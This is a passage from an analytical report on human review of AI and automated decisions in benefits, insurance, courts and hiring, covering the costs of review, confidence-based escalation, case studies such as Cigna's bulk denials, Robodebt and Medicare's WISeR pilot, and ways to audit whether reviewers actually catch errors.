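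Chohlas-Wood (2026) made similar calculations for US food stamps in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. The paper simulated two ways of finding errors before payment. In one, reviewers search cases that a statistical model rates as risky. In the other, they first check specific discrepancies flagged by an AI, then search risky cases that have no flags. Getting a state below 6 per cent typically cost about seven times as much with the first method as with the second.

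Much of that advantage depends on the simulation's assumptions. It assumed that reviewers took 5 minutes to check a flag and corrected 80 per cent of the real errors, while an unprompted check of one part of a case took 10 minutes and succeeded half the time. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success of unprompted checks to 80 per cent, the cost ratio fell from seven to 2.8. The simulation also assumed throughout that 80 per cent of flags were real. If only 44 per cent were, as in the example above, reviewers would have to check nearly twice as many flags for each real error. A state should measure the share of real flags in its own files before it relies on the projected savings.

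### When a refusal costs more than a grant

So far every error has counted the same, but a wrongful refusal can leave Joan, the claimant whose savings looked too high, without rent money, while a wrongful grant costs the office a payment. Suppose 300 of the 500 wrong drafts in the first example are wrongful refusals and 200 are wrongful grants, and the office considers one wrongful refusal as bad as five wrongful grants. The table compares the results from two groups of reviewers with the result of accepting every draft.

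| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft accepted | 300 | 200 | 500 | 1,700 |
| Lenient reviewers, 30% catch rate | 180 | 360 | 540 | 1,260 |
| Suspicious reviewers, 60% catch rate | 360 | 30 | 390 | 1,830 |

The lenient reviewers correct 140 wrongful refusals and only 10 wrongful grants, and most of the errors they introduce are wrongful grants. The suspicious reviewers correct 190 wrongful grants and 110 wrongful refusals, but they also turn 170 correct grants into refusals. If all errors count equally, the suspicious reviewers reduce the total and the lenient ones increase it. Weighting wrongful refusals more than about three times as heavily as wrongful grants reverses both conclusions.

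In the Los Angeles trial on debt buyers' default judgments, a court that granted every request would have missed all 11 defects that should have barred judgment. Worledge and colleagues report that students without the AI tool missed 3 but wrongly rejected 18 per cent of the valid requests, or about 35. Students with the tool missed 2 and wrongly rejected half as many valid requests.

Wrongful judgments should count for more than wrongful rejections, because a company whose valid request the court rejects can presumably try again, while a defendant who never responded may lose part of their wages. If both errors count equally, both groups did worse than a court that checked nothing. Review without the tool is worthwhile if a wrongful judgment is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful rejection, and review with the tool is worthwhile if it is more than about twice as bad.

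Official statistics can leave out wrongful denials, the more serious error. Auditors calculate the food-stamp error rate by adding overpayments to underpayments in a sample of households that receive benefits, so it excludes families that the office wrongly refused. A state that judged its reviewers by this rate alone could reward them for being too suspicious. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation can't establish whether AI flags would reduce wrongful denials.

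US law requires the Social Security Administration (2025) to review at least half of certain favourable disability decisions before they take effect, but requires no such review of refusals. A predictive model selects from the favourable decisions most likely to be wrong. For the 2024 financial year, the agency expected its reviews of one group of awards, those to adults on low incomes, to turn 1,055 into denials. That was 1.2 per cent of the awards reviewed, or one in every 83. An office that does 83 reviews to stop one wrongful grant should be willing to do at least as many to stop one wrongful refusal.

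### How many hours the review needs

The Los Angeles court needs 2,000 hours a year to review 30,000 requests at four minutes each. The research assistants who audited the court's cases took 14.1 minutes per case to apply the full guidelines, and at that pace the same requests would take 7,050 hours. If one employee has 1,500 hours a year for this work, the court needs 1.3 employees for four-minute reviews, or 4.7 if reviewers apply the full guidelines.

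The AI tool would close only part of that gap. Even if it saved 26 per cent of the time, as in the trial, the careful review would still take about 5,200 hours.

The careful review takes 5,050 more hours than the quick one, and whether those hours are worthwhile depends on the errors they prevent. If the careful review prevented a thousand erroneous judgments a year, roughly the number that Worledge and colleagues suspect the court issues, preventing each one would take about five extra hours of staff time, or about ten if it prevented only half that many.

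*Counting the Bandages* turns the same reasoning into a test for any attempt to save time. The test divides the time saved per case by the increase in the error rate. In an earlier experiment, consultants with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it finished one task 11.5 minutes sooner, but their share of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so the AI saved time overall only if someone could find and correct each additional wrong answer in less than that.

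An office can apply this test to its reviewers. In the first example, suppose reviewers halve their time per file from 20 minutes to 10. The office saves 1,667 hours and finalises 150 more wrong verdicts, which is about 11 hours saved per extra error. An appeal could easily take longer than that, counting the time of the claimant, the referee and whoever reopens the file. Many of the 150 people would never appeal, and a count of hours would omit their losses.

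In the checking role, the 1,600 re-evaluations take 400 hours at 15 minutes each, in addition to all the time spent on the first verdicts. In either role, the office should calculate the hours from the time a careful review takes. If it starts from its current staff instead, reviewers will have to fit the work into the hours available, and the catch rate will probably fall.

### Letting the AI's confidence set the depth of review

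An office short of reviewers' time may want people to review only the cases the software is unsure about, which is called selective escalation. The confidence threshold is hard to choose because language models are often overconfident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that sets the threshold from human verdicts. They tested it on models choosing the better of two AI-written answers or summaries, which is a simpler task than adjudication.

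The method starts with about 500 cases that people have already judged. The model also judges each case and gives a confidence. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, the method counts how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it. It then calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. If that rate is below the chosen limit, the method lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

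Suppose the limit is 10 per cent. At one threshold, 200 cases qualify and the model disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 per cent, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, 300 cases qualify and the model disagrees on 24, or 8 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be slightly above 10 per cent, so this threshold fails and the office keeps the previous one.

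The guarantee can be written as

P(AI verdict = human verdict | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky sample of human verdicts. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10 per cent and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of their data. With a target of 90 per cent agreement on the summaries, the method met the target in 90.8 per cent of runs, and the models judged 55.7 per cent of the cases. Simply accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90 per cent met the target in only 42 per cent of runs.

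This is better than trusting a model's stated confidence, but it guarantees only agreement with people, who may be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted cases, so software that mishandled every claim involving a relative's money could stay within a 10 per cent limit if such claims were rare, and it would refuse Joan with high confidence.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the 500 used to set the threshold. Suppose that, among the cases the software is confident about, it disagrees with officials on 5 per cent of ordinary claims and 60 per cent of claims involving a relative's money. If claims involving a relative's money make up 5 per cent of these cases, the overall disagreement rate is 7.75 per cent. If a new rule then makes claimants declare joint accounts, and this raises the share to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises to 16 per cent, even though the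 software and the threshold haven't changed.

Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by setting the threshold on answers from one group of chatbots and applying it to answers from another. The method still met its targets more than 90 per cent of the time. That is encouraging for small changes, but a new benefit rule can change which verdict is right. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which proposes a method for use when conditions change, finds no such guarantee in the earlier work on AI decision models that it reviews.

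If an AI may only recommend, it can't replace the reviewer, however confident it is. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the software accepts its own confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger model, whose verdict is final, so no person decides at either stage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) marks uncertain cases for human review, but its experiments didn't include that review, so they can't show whether people would have judged those cases well.

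An office can still use confidence to decide how long Pryce spends on a file. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a formula for when review is worth its cost, which also works as a rough guide to when a full review is. The chance that the draft is right must be below

1 − reviewer's remaining error rate − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

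Suppose reviewers still get 3 per cent of cases wrong after a full review, which costs 20. If a wrongful refusal costs 1,000, a draft refusal needs a full review whenever the chance that it is right is below 95 per cent. If a wrongful grant costs 200, a draft grant needs one below 87 per cent. Refusals therefore need a full review more often, even at the same confidence level. Grave cases should get a full review regardless of confidence.

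Suppose the office is confident about 6,000 of its 10,000 drafts and spends 5 minutes reviewing each of those and 20 minutes on each of the other 4,000. Review then takes 1,833 hours, compared with 3,333 if every draft gets 20 minutes. If 2 per cent of these 6,000 drafts are wrong and the short review catches 40 per cent of the wrong ones, it reduces errors overall only if reviewers introduce errors into fewer than about 0.8 per cent of the correct ones. By error counts alone, the office might do better to drop the short review.

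This is a serious argument against the rule, and for small refunds it may be decisive. But the 2 per cent figure is reliable only while the cases stay the same, and the office needs fresh human verdicts on confident cases to check whether they have. Verdicts from reviewers who have already seen the draft are poor evidence for this. The office could give 300 randomly chosen confident cases a full review with the draft hidden, which would add 75 hours and provide some independent verdicts for resetting the threshold.

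## How weak confirmation steps have failed

Someone who spends five minutes on a draft and catches 40 per cent of its errors is still reviewing it. In several large systems, the person at the confirmation step did far less than that, or couldn't act on what they noticed. Most of these systems were simpler than a language model. One was a list of approved tests, and another divided a year's income by 26. The weaknesses were in the human part of the process, and better drafting software would not have fixed them.

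### No time: Cigna's bulk denials

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records, read the coverage policy and use professional judgment. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, did none of these things for some claims.

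Cigna's software checked claims against a list, called PXDX, of the tests and treatments accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial. A doctor then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

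The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At four minutes each, the time court staff in Los Angeles have for a default judgment, they would have taken 20,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her 40 hours at the average pace. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

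The speed made small claims worth denying. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014, it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and it added the test. It also estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PXDX denial.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few patients who appealed, after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after he had taken the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

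Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The reporters couldn't establish how many claims the system approved, so it may well have sped up many payments. But quick approvals don't explain how a doctor could examine a refusal in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the figures.

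The company already had evidence of the problem, because it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared. If the average time per case is too short to open a file, doctors can't be reviewing the cases. An insurer could find this problem before launch by multiplying the expected number of denials by the time one careful review takes.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. One plaintiff's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, according to the blog Crooks and Liars (2023). California's SB 1120, passed the next year, would make it hard to defend signing a file without opening it.

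### No authority in practice: profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014, Polish employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. An adviser asked each person 24 set questions, and software assigned the profile. People in the third profile, whom the software rated as furthest from finding work, could get little help. The adviser could change the profile, and was supposed to when it didn't fit the person.

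Advisers did this in 0.58 per cent of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, studied the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Panoptykon, and later AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, suggested that the rate was low because advisers had little time, they worried about how their supervisors would react, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were.

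The officials almost never departed from the tool's results, yet AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that many of them considered it useless in their daily work. Something other than agreement was probably stopping them from making changes. The count of changes may also miss some disagreement, since an adviser who expected a bad result could have steered the answers during the interview.

An office could have investigated this cheaply by asking advisers anonymously whether they had ever wanted to change a profile but hadn't. It could also have given some advisers the interview answers without the profile and compared their choices with the software's. The people being profiled had no formal way to appeal, so the offices didn't learn of mistakes through appeals either.

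Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that the government couldn't use a ministerial regulation to set which data it collected for profiling. The government abolished the profiling in December 2019, so nobody found out whether advisers with more support would have used their power to override the software. The lesson for a benefits office is that Pryce, the official who reviews the drafts, needs to see that colleagues have overridden the software without suffering for it.

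### Targets that reward volume: Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt tried to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, the scheme could spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits. Averaging gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income, so she appears to owe money.

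Before Robodebt, a compliance officer looked at the income mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt's defenders cited these older reviews to argue that the department had matched data and averaged income for years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, examined how the officer's role had changed. From 2016, a letter told recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the software averaged their income and raised a debt without an officer examining it.

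Later versions of the scheme gave staff more contact with recipients but kept averaging as the fallback, so an officer could handle a case personally, follow every instruction, and still demand money that the recipient didn't owe. This failure differs from Cigna's because more time on each file would not have helped an officer whose instructions required the wrong sum.

The pressure for volume came from the government, which had counted on more than a billion dollars of savings before the scheme had shown that it could find real debts. A review added to those savings only if it ended in a debt, and the fastest way to raise more debts was to remove the slow step in which an officer looked for payslips. The department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 letters a week.

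By the time the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the unlawful debts totalled about 1.7 billion dollars and affected more than 430,000 people. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The department received clear warnings. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average didn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, even after he ruled the same way again. Also in 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about the errors she saw. An office that keeps losing the same argument on appeal and never contests the result has good evidence that its reviewers are applying a bad rule.

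The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later refunded the money. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. A budget can keep a savings target without doing this damage if the office subtracts from its savings every debt it later cancels and the cost of cancelling it, and doesn't pass the target on to the people who review cases.

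### A check added late: Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the MiDAS system in October 2013. It looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported, and it could spread income over weeks in which a person hadn't earned it. When it found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work. A missing or unsatisfactory reply could lead to a finding of fraud, and the claimant then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

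The agency later reviewed its own findings, and Robert Charette reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that was wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

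The two groups may have differed from the start, so we can't conclude that people halved the error rate. If staff mostly handled cases in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire, they had more evidence, and perhaps stronger cases. The label "some human involvement" could also cover anything from a proper investigation to a single keystroke. The percentages cover only people whom the agency accused, so they don't measure how many weak accusations staff stopped before a finding.

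The 44 per cent is alarming even on the most generous reading, because about 10,000 people received a false finding of fraud although a person had taken part in every one of those cases. Staff became involved only after the software had compared the records, treated the conflict as suspected fraud and asked the claimant to explain it. They then had to decide whether to drop an existing accusation, and an unanswered questionnaire looked like support for it. In Pryce's office, the equivalent would be receiving the file of Joan, the claimant whose savings looked too high, under the heading "undeclared money".

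Appeals should have revealed the problem early, but people who never saw the questionnaire may also have missed the deadline to appeal. Many of them first learned something was wrong when money was deducted from their wages or tax refund. If the agency had telephoned a hundred of the people who hadn't replied, it would quickly have learned that they often hadn't read the message.

Michigan stopped making fraud findings by software alone in August 2015, nearly two years after the launch, and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Adding a person at the end helped but, judging by the 44 per cent, wasn't enough. A person should decide whether a mismatch is suspicious before the office sends an accusation.

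### Unequal effort: immigration recommendations in the UK

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases and actions to immigration enforcement officials. The official is supposed to consider each recommendation and may accept or reject it. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool after a long freedom-of-information dispute. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one.

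The Home Office replied that IPIC follows rules, helps staff to organise their work, and doesn't decide anything, because an official reviews every recommendation. That may be true, but the published documents don't include a rejection rate or a sample of recommendations that someone checked for accuracy. This case is therefore evidence that the design is risky, but not that it led to errors.

Requiring officials to explain each rejection in writing can make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, doubts ten of them, and writes explanations only for the three he is surest are wrong. The records would show a rejection rate of 5 per cent, and managers might take this as proof that the tool is right 95 per cent of the time.

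An auditor can check whether a form makes rejecting the AI's recommendation harder than confirming it by counting the clicks and words each answer requires, without any case data. The office can then test whether the difference affects decisions by requiring the same one-sentence reason for both answers in a few teams. If those teams reject more often than before, the original form had been discouraging rejections.

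### Review of only some cases: job applicants

Employers who buy recruitment software usually get a score for each applicant, and a manager decides whom to interview. *Meaningful human involvement*, published in 2026 by the ICO, the UK regulator, reports that employers using such scores were often making solely automated decisions in practice. Most of the employers the ICO asked believed that the software only supported their decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates by hand.

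The managers concentrated on the applicants with high scores, who got a real review in which someone weighed their answers. Managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants, and either approved the rejection without thought or did nothing. In the ICO's case study, the software labels applications green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all of them, but she reads the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one.

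This reverses the asymmetric compromise, since a person reviewed the applications that were likely to succeed while software alone handled the rejections. A manager with five posts to fill has no obvious reason to read the rejected applications, because doing so rarely helps her fill a post.

An average review time can hide how little time the manager spends on rejected applications. Suppose 500 people apply, and the software labels 50 green, 150 amber and 300 red. The manager spends six minutes on each green application, one minute on each amber one and two seconds on each red one. Her average is 55 seconds per application, which looks respectable for a first sift. An employer would see the problem if it calculated the average for each colour, or counted how many rejected applicants' answers anyone had opened.

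Managers have always skimmed large piles of applications, and a tired manager with 500 paper forms may reject people for worse reasons than a score. But if many employers use the same software, it could mark the same applicant red at all of them without any person having read her answers.

The ICO lets employers either give every applicant meaningful human involvement or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. Configuring the software doesn't count as human involvement, because staff do it long before anyone applies. This choice is sensible, and for a vacancy with thousands of applicants the second option will often be the honest one. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely.

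### Money: Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, a form of the US government's health insurance for older people, rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment until the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched the WISeR pilot in January 2026. In six states, doctors now ask a private contractor to approve certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. If a doctor doesn't ask, the claim is reviewed before payment. The contractors use AI, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

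Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* quotes the chief executive of the Oklahoma contractor as saying that the company's computers could approve but never deny. This matches the compromise in which only adverse verdicts need a person, and it gives the clinician the same implied hint that the answer should be no.

The payment scheme adds a stronger push in the same direction, because contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the programme, puts the share at up to 20 per cent in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered puts it at up to 25 per cent in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, and adds that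 CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

In its defence, CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it audits contractors' decisions, reduces their pay for inaccurate ones and may remove a contractor that is often wrong. A contractor gets nothing for a refusal that a patient or doctor overturns on appeal. It also pays to process requests, including unlimited resubmissions, and receives only one payment per patient, so a careless refusal can cost it money. CMS also argues that the programme covers procedures with a history of fraud and overuse. Doctors who complain about refusals have a financial interest too, because they are paid for the procedures they perform.

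Records that EFF (2026) obtained show that low quality scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, which may be too little to deter wrongful refusals. Suppose, as an invented example, that a contractor earns 200 dollars for each refusal that stands. If it correctly refuses 1,500 requests, it earns 300,000 dollars. If it also wrongly refuses 500, and 100 of those are overturned on appeal, 1,900 refusals stand and it earns 380,000 dollars. A 10 per cent penalty reduces that to 342,000 dollars, which is still 42,000 dollars more than it would have earned from the correct refusals alone.

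The example leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and the threat of removal, and the threat may well be the stronger deterrent. The example also depends on how many people appeal. At Cigna the expected figure was 5 per cent, and if appeals are that rare under WISeR, contractors will seldom lose payment for overturned refusals.

### What the Texas figures can show

The most quoted evidence about WISeR's human check comes from Texas, where the contractor is Cohere Health. Washington Post Intelligence reported early in 2026 that 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review. Later accounts give conflicting descriptions of these two numbers.

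PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports an approval rate of 62 per cent on first submission, rising to 84 per cent after physician review. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of EFF's complaint, compares the figures as though the 84 per cent applied to requests the AI had denied.

The figures make sense only if 84 per cent is the final approval rate in Texas, which means that of every 100 requests, 62 are approved at first, another 22 are approved later and 16 fail. If physicians had instead approved 84 per cent of the 38 requests not approved at first, they would have approved about 32, making the final approval rate 94 per cent. That would be slightly above the 92 per cent for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, but both EFF and Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal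 Following GAO Determination* (2026) present the Texas rate as lower.

Physicians apparently approved 22 of the 38 requests that had stalled, or 58 per cent. Whether this shows that the confirmation step worked depends on when they approved them. CMS requires a clinician to review every request before the contractor refuses it. If the software approved the 62 per cent by itself, and a physician then approved 22 more before any refusal went out, the step was working well, because reviewers were reversing the software more than half the time instead of rubber-stamping its results.

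But "on first submission" suggests that the 38 may have been actual refusals, which a clinician had already reviewed. West explains in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* that doctors in Texas can resubmit a refused request and ask to discuss it with a specialist. On this reading, 22 patients in every 100 first got a refusal that a later review reversed. Some of those refusals may have been due to a missing document rather than a reviewer's mistake. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to improve as doctors learn what documents to send, which better fits the reading that the 38 were refusals.

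The same two numbers are therefore consistent with a check that worked or one that failed. Telling which would require four counts: requests the software didn't approve, requests a clinician approved before any refusal, requests that succeeded on resubmission without new documents, and requests that succeeded on appeal. The third count matters most, because a request that fails and then succeeds on identical evidence points to a poor first review.

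The comparison with Medicare Advantage is weaker still. Its 92 per cent approval rate includes partial approvals and covers a much wider range of treatment. CMS chose the WISeR procedures because it suspected waste, so one would expect a lower approval rate if it was right. The Texas figures also come from a single state in the first weeks of the programme, as the Medicare Policy Initiative points out.

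### What else is known, and where the programme stands

EFF's records show more worrying results in some other states. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which handles Washington State, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some after 23 days.

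A long wait can do the same harm as a refusal, but no clinician has to review a delay. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, includes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks took four to eight. One patient, Michael Edgerly, waited more than seven weeks for approval of an injection for severe back pain, almost four of them after a refusal that the contractor later reversed. The senator opposes the programme and the surveyed hospitals lose money from it, but CMS's own letters confirm that delays were common.

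Patients are also getting fewer of these procedures. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 per cent and the other procedures by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Whether it was necessary affects the contractors' pay only if an audit or an appeal decides the question.

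It isn't clear who decides. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that CMS had effectively transferred authority over some claims to the companies. But an unnamed engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final determinations and the AI plays little part. Having a named reviewer for each refusal would prevent this dispute.

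WISeR was still running as of early November 2026. The Accountability Office had also found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. That finding allowed the Senate to vote on repeal in July, but the repeal failed by 46 votes to 50. A House committee approved a ban on funding, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR in place. That law expires on 11 December, so the next spending bill could still end the programme. Otherwise, CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

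In April, CMS postponed two of the procedures and threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio contractor, whose online portal wasn't ready. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, CMS still plans to add services and to exempt doctors whose requests are nearly always approved. None of this changes how CMS pays the pilot's contractors. It could pay them a fixed fee per request and reward them for decisions that an independent clinician would also have made from the same file. It already pays the cost of reviews by the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims.

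### Causes, signs and remedies

Most of these systems had more than one weakness. Cigna's doctors lacked time, received monthly scorecards, and worked for an employer that saved money on each refusal. If Cigna had only slowed them down, the scorecards would have pushed them to speed up again. A designer who finds one of the signs below should look for the others before choosing a remedy. The last column gives the change that most directly addresses each cause.

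| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No time (Cigna) | Total review hours divided by cases is less than the time needed to open a file | Calculate staffing from a careful review; block approval of an unopened file |
| No authority in practice (Poland) | Reviewers distrust the tool but almost never depart from it | Let an override stand without a supervisor's approval; ask reviewers anonymously what stops them |
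| Targets that reward volume (Robodebt) | Managers count debts or refusals; the office loses appeals on the same point and carries on | Subtract cancelled verdicts from the target; make repeated losses on appeal trigger a review of the rule |
| A check added late (Michigan) | The file reaches the reviewer as an accusation; silence counts as evidence | Have a person judge the mismatch before the office accuses anyone; confirm that the message arrived |
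| Unequal effort (IPIC) | Rejecting a recommendation takes more clicks or words than accepting it | Require the same short reason for both |
| Review of only some cases (recruitment) | Review time and opened files differ sharply between high and low scores | Review every adverse verdict, or declare it automated and provide the safeguards |
| Money (WISeR) | The reviewer's employer earns more when the answer is no | Pay a fixed fee per case; make the penalty for a wrong refusal larger than the gain from it |

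## Testing whether the human check works

The Polish employment advisers changed only 0.58 per cent of their software's profiles. They probably had reasons other than agreement for leaving the rest unchanged, but careful advisers with a very accurate tool could have produced the same figure. The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people notice, so an auditor has to measure these separately.

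### Why a 3 per cent override rate proves nothing

Suppose three offices each process 1,000 AI drafts, and reviewers in each override 30 of them, or 3 per cent.

| Reviewers | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Overrides | Wrong verdicts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Rubber-stamping | 200 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 170 |
| Meddling | 20 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 40 |

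The careful reviewers' AI was wrong in 3 per cent of cases, and they caught every error. The rubber-stampers' AI was wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and they caught only 15 per cent of its errors. The meddlers had the best AI, but they finalised twice as many wrong verdicts as it would have produced alone.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that experts examine high-stakes cases more closely, so they may override more recommendations in those cases even if the AI is no worse at them.

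Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, which separates the errors people find from their false alarms. For a confirmation step, the corresponding measures are the catch rate and the rate at which reviewers make correct drafts wrong. An office needs both rates to determine whether review meets the break-even condition.

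Asking organisations whether they check AI outputs does little to show whether the checks work. In government research quoted in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent of UK organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These are self-reports, as was Cigna's statement that its doctors examined claims.

### Time per case

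The easiest test needs only the office's log and a stopwatch. The auditor reads about 30 typical files carefully and times each one. Suppose none takes less than six minutes, but the log shows that Pryce, the benefits official, approved 40 per cent of his refusals in under two minutes. He can't have read those files properly, even if the refusals were correct.

Long reading times prove much less than short ones, as the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues showed, and an official can leave a file open while at lunch. The auditor should therefore count the reviews that were too short, separately for awards and refusals, rather than rely on the average reading time.

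The time of day may matter too. CASRA's newsletter *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which airport baggage screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy, and then fell faster. Reading a file is a different task, but an auditor can easily compare the last hour of Pryce's day with the first.

The auditor should also read a sample of reviewers' reasons for agreeing with the AI. In 2019, the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*. A reviewer who always agrees but cites the right page each time would not be flagged under that description.

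### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong recommendation placed among real ones. The auditor knows which recommendations were seeded, so the share of them that reviewers correct directly measures the catch rate.

Airports have used this method for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other threats into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport where the system adds a false threat to about 3 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the system added it. If it did, the screener must inspect the bag again without the false item.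 The false threats also keep screeners in practice, because real bombs are rare.

Buser and colleagues compared almost 1.2 million of these tests with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the projected images are a useful measure. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for projected threats. An office should likewise expect its reviewers to catch a somewhat higher share of seeded errors than of real ones.

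The ICO includes a similar test in its list of controls for AI decisions. In "mystery shopping exercises", an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

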